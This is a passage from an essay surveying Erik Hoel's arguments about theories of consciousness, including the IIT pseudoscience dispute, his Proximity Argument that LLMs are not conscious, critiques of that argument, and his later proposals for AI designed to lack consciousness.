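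Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, raised a different objection, that Kleiner and Hoel defined independence so that falsification follows almost by definition. On a broader definition, some changes to a system's inner workings would leave the theory's prediction in agreement with the reports. Kleiner and Hoel would then have to show, for each theory, that a change that breaks this agreement is possible. This matters most for functionalist theories, which hold that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do, not what they are made of. Hoel replied in his 2026 paper that if predictions always change in step with inferences, the theory is trivial.

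That paper, first posted in December 2025, also contains a theorem aimed at functionalist theories. Any behaviour that a computer can produce has a shortest program that produces it, even if nobody knows how to find that program. Suppose a theory attributes consciousness to a program because of how the program works, for example because it has a workspace. One can replace that program with the shortest one that behaves identically. If the theory's prediction changes, the substitution argument applies. If the prediction stays the same for every program with that behaviour, only the behaviour matters and the theory is trivial. Hoel applies this to higher-order theories, the kind Lau advocates.

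The first half of the theorem adds a useful case because it swaps one program for another, so it doesn't depend on physical wiring. The second half is less secure, because behaviour in Hoel's sense covers everything the system would do in response to any input, whereas an experimenter sees only a few responses. Under a theory that requires flexible behaviour across many situations for experience, a machine that answers "red" to everything has no experience, but someone who had only shown it red cards might infer that it experiences red. Prediction and inference can therefore disagree in a particular experiment. Hoel could reply that the experimenter should look at more of the behaviour before inferring anything, but he would then have to show that this would remove every disagreement.

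### The 2025 exchange

In March 2025 IIT-Concerned and colleagues set out the signatories' case in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. This argument is clearer than the letter's demand for a test of the theory "as a whole". It also fits the unfolding argument, since better equipment would not reveal a difference in behaviour between two systems that behave identically.

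Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, replied that IIT explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They presented the dispute as a clash between IIT, which starts from experience, and most of its opponents, who start from the computations a system performs. According to The New York Times, they also wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

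Several of them had defended this approach earlier in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), which accepts that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools but rejects the assumption that science can account only for objective properties. If each person's own experience counts as evidence, an unfolded network's reports need not carry the same weight as a human's. Kleiner and Hoel had already argued that a theory built on the structure of experience could do without experimental tests only if experience allowed just one such theory, and that nobody had shown this for IIT. Barrett and colleagues likewise say that someone would still have to prove that IIT's mathematics is the only kind consistent with its starting points.

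Tononi's reply has 22 authors, including Hoel. In 2023 Hoel said he had not published with Tononi in many years, but that is no longer true. Signing the reply did not settle his own view. In his 2026 paper he cites it for the idea that consciousness science might rely on first-person evidence, and he calls ignoring reports from substituted systems conceptually possible but "restrictive".

Gomez-Marin and Seth also assessed the charge of pseudoscience and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute. Seth and Barrett later assessed the theory itself in more detail. They distinguish a "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities in every physical system, from a "weak" IIT, in which researchers look for useful links between integrated information and consciousness in particular experiments. The signatories' objection applies to the strong version, while scientists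 can test the weak version much as they test any other theory of the brain.

### Does a shared problem clear IIT?

Hoel shows that the signatories had no good reason to single IIT out for failing a test that its main rivals also fail. But a signatory could accept his whole argument and conclude that several theories are pseudoscience, because he doesn't show that IIT is testable.

The demand to test a theory "as a whole" is also stricter than normal scientific practice. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described research programmes as having a hard core of ideas that researchers protect and a belt of adjustable assumptions that they use to make predictions. Experiments usually test the belt, so on this view it is normal to test what the signatories called "auxiliary components". But Hoel can't easily use this defence, because he and Kleiner argued that a programme is degenerating in Lakatos's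 sense if every prediction faces a possible substitution.

Hoel also gives too little weight to a difference in scope between IIT and its rivals. A supporter of GNWT can limit the theory to human brains and say nothing about unfolded networks or grids of logic gates. A theory can be precise about human brains without covering anything else, though Hoel treats the omission as a lack of precision. Strong IIT applies to every physical system, so it makes many more claims that nobody can check. Its rivals share the problem when their supporters present them as accounts of what consciousness is in general, as many do.

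A republished version of Hoel's post carried the headline "No current theory of consciousness is scientific", which an editor probably wrote. Those words do not appear in the newsletter post, where he repeatedly calls IIT and its rivals scientific theories. The closest statement in his work is in his paper with Kleiner, which says that if independence holds, it is likely that "no current theory of consciousness is correct". A theory can be incorrect and still be scientific, and the headline also omits the condition.

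### Hoel's changing verdict

In 2023 Hoel called IIT "a good model theory", meaning that its precision let researchers see problems that stayed hidden in vaguer theories. In August 2025 he said it was the only proposal in the field that deserved to be called a theory. But by December he was listing it among the theories that substitutions falsify before anyone runs an experiment.

These judgements are compatible, since a theory can be the most clearly stated in its field and still be false. Hoel's paper with Kleiner already contained the reasoning behind the last judgement. But in 2023 he presented the substitution argument as a substantial problem with several possible solutions, including testing theories only on humans, and did not say that it refuted IIT. By December 2025 he had a candidate theory with lenient dependency, based on continual learning, in which every experience changes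 the system that has it. He could now reject IIT without concluding that consciousness was beyond the reach of science.

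## What did Hoel go on to conclude about AI minds?

Hoel's 2023 post contains almost nothing about AI. The signatories had listed AI sentience and its regulation among the issues that belief in IIT could affect, but he did not respond to this point. He said in The Intrinsic Perspective only that one can apply IIT to any system, including a laptop, and that the answer is often that the system isn't conscious.

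In his December 2025 paper, which contains the theorem about shortest programs, Hoel mainly sets out to prove that large language models (LLMs) are not conscious. LLMs are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that learn to predict and produce text. Hoel ties the project to the 2023 dispute. Researchers have hundreds of theories of consciousness and no agreed way to choose among them, and even a well-funded adversarial collaboration had failed and ended in accusations of pseudoscience, so he wanted an answer about LLMs that did not depend on any one theory being right.

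Hoel could have reached the same conclusion more quickly with IIT. Signals in a transformer, the design behind LLMs, travel in one direction, so its Φ is zero. He mentions this but doesn't rely on it.

He also gives a reason for urgency similar to the signatories'. He writes that wrongly believing LLMs are conscious could lead to bad regulation and more "AI psychosis", while wrongly denying it could lead people to mistreat something that can suffer.

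### The Proximity Argument

Hoel starts from the dilemma that he and Kleiner had described, in which a theory of consciousness is either trivial or open to refutation by substitution. He then compares three systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs:

- L is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with the response to it.
- N is a neural network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. A mathematical theorem guarantees that such a network, if it is wide enough, can match any continuous function as closely as one likes.
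- M is the LLM, which has many layers.

For a model that reads 1,000 word-fragments at a time from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table L would need 10^5000 rows, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But Hoel needs L to be well defined, not practical. He points out that researchers already know how to carry out each conversion from M to L, and thinks someone might manage it today for a small enough language model.

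Hoel argues that L cannot be conscious. Nothing happens inside it except finding a row, so a theory that called it conscious would have to rely on its inputs and outputs alone. Such a theory would be trivial, and Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false.

A theory that counts M as conscious must therefore rest on something that M has and L lacks. Few such differences exist, because M is close to N and N is close to L. M and N are both made of artificial neurons running on a computer and differ mainly in how those neurons are arranged. One can build L as a very wide version of N, with one hidden unit for each possible input. Hoel calls the set of differences between two such systems their "substitution distance", and the argument takes its name from the closeness of M, N and L.

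He then rules out the remaining theories. One theory might be that M is conscious because it has many layers. Replacing M with N refutes this, because the layers disappear while every response stays the same. The same argument refutes a theory based on any other property that differs along the chain from M to L. In a June 2026 essay, *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, Hoel describes this as shaving an LLM, removing one layer after another until nothing is left that a theory could connect to an experience.

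The result covers only "baseline" LLMs after training, and his example is the original GPT-4. It does not rule out conscious AI in general, or consciousness during training. Within those limits he was completely confident: "It is not arguing about probabilities. LLMs are not conscious", he wrote in *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, the newsletter post that announced the paper. The post also introduced Bicameral Labs, a nonprofit he had founded to pursue this line of research, and asked for donors.

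### Does it prove that LLMs are not conscious?

The last step has a problem. Hoel says that L refutes a theory on which M is conscious and L is not, because L produces all the same claims to be conscious as M, and L's claims would be false under the theory. But Hoel has just argued that L is not conscious. By his own reasoning, L's claims are false and the theory is right about L, so it seems odd to reject the theory for that result.

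Hoel replies that anyone who believes M is conscious because of what M says must give the same words from L the same weight. That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's testimony. It shows that M's words are not evidence of consciousness, but not that M lacks consciousness. The philosopher Tom McClelland argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) that solid scientific evidence on AI consciousness is hard to come by and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. This part of Hoel's argument supports McClelland's conclusion better than it supports Hoel's.

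Hoel must assume that trivial theories are false to get from "no evidence" to "not conscious". He says this assumes only that a scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists, and that anyone who rejects the assumption can read "not conscious" as "no non-trivial theory is available". I think his argument supports that reading better than the literal one.

Even as Hoel states it, the assumption is not quite enough, because the informative theory would also have to cover machines. A testable theory that covered only human brains could be true whether or not LLMs are conscious. Hoel considers limiting the science to humans and replies that nobody would then have a reason to think LLMs are conscious. He may be right, but that is again an absence of evidence that they are conscious, rather than evidence that they are not.

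The blogger jacktlab objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the proof assumes two established views are wrong. The first, illusionism, holds that there is nothing more to experience than the processes that lead people to report it. The blogger compares this to temperature, which is just whatever makes mercury rise and paper burn, so nobody asks whether a gas that does all this is "really" hot. The second, interactionist dualism, holds that the mind is not physical but affects the brain, so scientists could in principle detect its effects. The blogger also offers a parody in which ghost investigators reject the theory that there are no ghosts because it would leave them without an informative theory of ghosts.

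A commenter writing as the paper's author replied that dualism and illusionism are both extreme views, and that LLMs would not be conscious on either. The reply works fairly well for dualism, since a mind that affected a computer would have to do so without disturbing the machine code. It works less well for illusionism. Illusionists in the critic's sense explain human consciousness by the role it plays, and an LLM with the same processes would be conscious in the same sense as a person. The commenter also granted that the proof, like any other, fails if one of its assumptions is false. The critic puts the chance that current LLMs are conscious in a morally relevant way well under 50%, and objects mainly to Hoel's certainty.

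### Why continual learning might save humans

If someone could write a lookup table for a person, the same argument would seem to show that people are not conscious. Hoel suspects that it may be impossible to define such a table for a brain, perhaps because of quantum effects or something nobody has foreseen. But his argument doesn't depend on this, and for the rest of the paper he assumes that substitutes for humans are possible.

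Hoel's main answer is continual learning. If you ask someone what a made-up word means, teach them the word, and ask again, the second answer differs because the lesson changed the person. A fixed table gives the same answer both times, so an experimenter who tests for learning will detect the difference. The table could match the person's answers only if someone supplied the whole history along with each question, which changes the input, or kept replacing the table with a new one copied from the person. Hoel says neither is a true substitute.

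The learning must also continue for as long as the person is conscious. If someone could be conscious under a theory during a minute in which they learned nothing, a fixed table could replace them for that minute and the dilemma would return. Hoel therefore suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience. He cites findings that neurons can come to represent a place after a single trial, and that connections in the brain can change within seconds. These findings show that brains can learn fast enough for his hypothesis, but not that every experience changes them.

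He points to latent learning, in which the brain changes before behaviour does, to show that such a theory isn't trivial. Two systems could then behave alike while the theory predicts different experiences for them. He holds this kind of mismatch against other theories. His defence is that he counts a theory as refuted only when nearly all its predictions fail, and leaves open whether a few mismatches matter.

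He also admits that he has ruled out only static substitutes. Someone might build a machine that learns exactly as a person does but by a different mechanism. That machine could refute the theory if the theory depends on the mechanism, but a theory that depends only on what the machine learns to do starts to look trivial. Hoel suggests that substitutes for learning systems may be much harder to define, but he has not shown that none exist.

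The distinction between learning and using a record also matters for AI. An LLM in a conversation appears to remember what the user said, but it receives the whole conversation again with each new message. Given the same text on a different day, it would assign the same probabilities to its next words. Hoel counts this as external memory, and an agent's notes in a file would seem to count as external memory too.

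But this depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the model and its notes count as one system, that system can answer the same question differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, so it is not static by Hoel's definition. He also speculates about a stricter idea, "mortal learning", in which there is no separate memory to read from or write to.

A model that updated its parameters with every experience would be a clearer exception. Hoel accepts that continual learning could change his result, but he treats it as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. He says that attaching a small learning module to an LLM would not necessarily make it conscious of its conversations.

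### Anthropic's "global workspace"

In July 2026 Hoel applied the dilemma to research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers had reported that language models contain a "global workspace", the structure that GNWT associates with consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel explains that they found it by measuring how much a small change in a model's internal activity alters its chance of producing a given word, now or later, averaged over many texts.

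He calls this a measure of reportability and says a theory of consciousness built on it is trivial. The researchers excluded the last few layers, where activity mostly matches the coming output, from the workspace, but they acknowledged that their way of choosing this cutoff was "somewhat post-hoc".

Hoel thinks one of the researchers' findings could be tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three sharply separated blocks, which the researchers compared to sensing, workspace and movement. Someone outside the company ran a similar analysis on openly available models and did not find the three blocks. Hoel suggests those models could act as substitutes for Claude, since they hold similar conversations without the same structure.

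Hoel's first criticism is stronger than his second. The outside analysis was not an exact replication, as he says, but its results raise doubts about whether the three blocks are a general feature of language models. His formal argument requires models with identical behaviour, and models that chat in a similar way do not meet that requirement. Anthropic's measure is also based on what a model is disposed to say, which can differ from what it does say, so the theory isn't trivial in the strictest sense. Hoel still has a point that a measure built from reports is poor independent evidence of anything beyond those reports.

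### Could AI bring on a second winter?

In 2023 Hoel feared that feuding researchers would discredit their own field. In an August 2025 interview with Big Think, he described another danger, this one from AI. He expects that if AI matches human intelligence, most people will decide that it is intelligent but not conscious. They may then conclude that consciousness does little, and so is not worth studying or does not exist. He called this "the most likely route to another consciousness winter".

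Four months later he published an argument for the view he had expected to cause the trouble. His June 2026 essay is partly an attempt to hold that view while avoiding the consequence he feared. He accepts that LLMs are intelligent, criticises Pope Leo XIV and the writer Ted Chiang for denying it, and gives two reasons why consciousness still matters.

One reason concerns value. Hoel wrote the essay in hospital after the birth of his third child, who would do very little for months but was still valuable. This reason holds no matter how capable AI becomes.

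His other reason is that a lack of consciousness may explain what LLMs do badly. He describes an AI agent that spent an hour waiting for its team's new leader to arrive, even though it was the leader. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that AI agents' results on long tasks, unlike people's, fit a constant risk of failure at each moment. Hoel suggests that people do better because they have access to their own earlier thoughts. But people also differ from LLMs in how they learn, remember and check their work, and any of these differences might explain the gap without consciousness. Tying the importance of consciousness to LLMs' failures is also risky, because each improvement in the models would make consciousness look less useful.

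Fleming, who helped draft the 2023 letter, expects something close to what Hoel fears but is not alarmed by it. He suggests that scientists may drop the notion of consciousness as separate from behaviour and function, much as biologists dropped the *élan vital*, the special spark that some 19th-century thinkers believed living things must have. Biologists went on studying life with more success. By that comparison, scientists could abandon Hoel's idea of consciousness without causing another winter in consciousness research. So far, AI seems to have made people more interested in consciousness.

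### AI designed not to be conscious

By November 2026 Hoel had become less certain that argument would settle whether AI is conscious. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), he wrote that no single scientific or philosophical paper was likely to bring consensus. He added that the case for AI consciousness had "objectively gotten stronger" over the past year because of new studies and changes in how developers build the systems, though he still did not say that ChatGPT is conscious.

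He proposed that developers build AI with as little potential for consciousness as possible. They could alter a model so that popular theories of consciousness no longer apply to it, move its design closer to a lookup table, or break up any experience it might have. The second method applies the Proximity Argument to AI design. Hoel wants developers to build systems such that "no current or future theory of consciousness could predict they are conscious".

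That goal relies on the argument's main assumption. Someone who thinks that conscious behaviour is enough for consciousness will still call a model conscious if it behaves the same way, however much developers alter it. The proposal is also in tension with the claim of proof, because if the 2025 argument worked, a baseline LLM would already meet the standard and developers would need new designs only for systems that go beyond it. But the plan makes good sense as a precaution for people who were not persuaded, since on most theories they would have less reason to worry about the altered system.

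Hoel also hopes the plan would make AI safer. He argues that an AI with good reason to believe it isn't conscious would know that its selfish goals cannot matter. But the AI might pursue them anyway, since a system can act on a goal without believing the goal matters morally.

The same caution appears in *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which Hoel wrote with Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute. They say that current neural networks are "unlikely to host consciousness", whereas a year earlier Hoel had refused to talk about probabilities. Their case against giving AI systems the rights of persons no longer depends on the disproof. They argue that such rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad, and that current systems would lack this even if they had some experience. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights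 monster"* (2026), Hoel adds the practical objection that AI systems can be copied, so they would soon outnumber human voters if they could vote.
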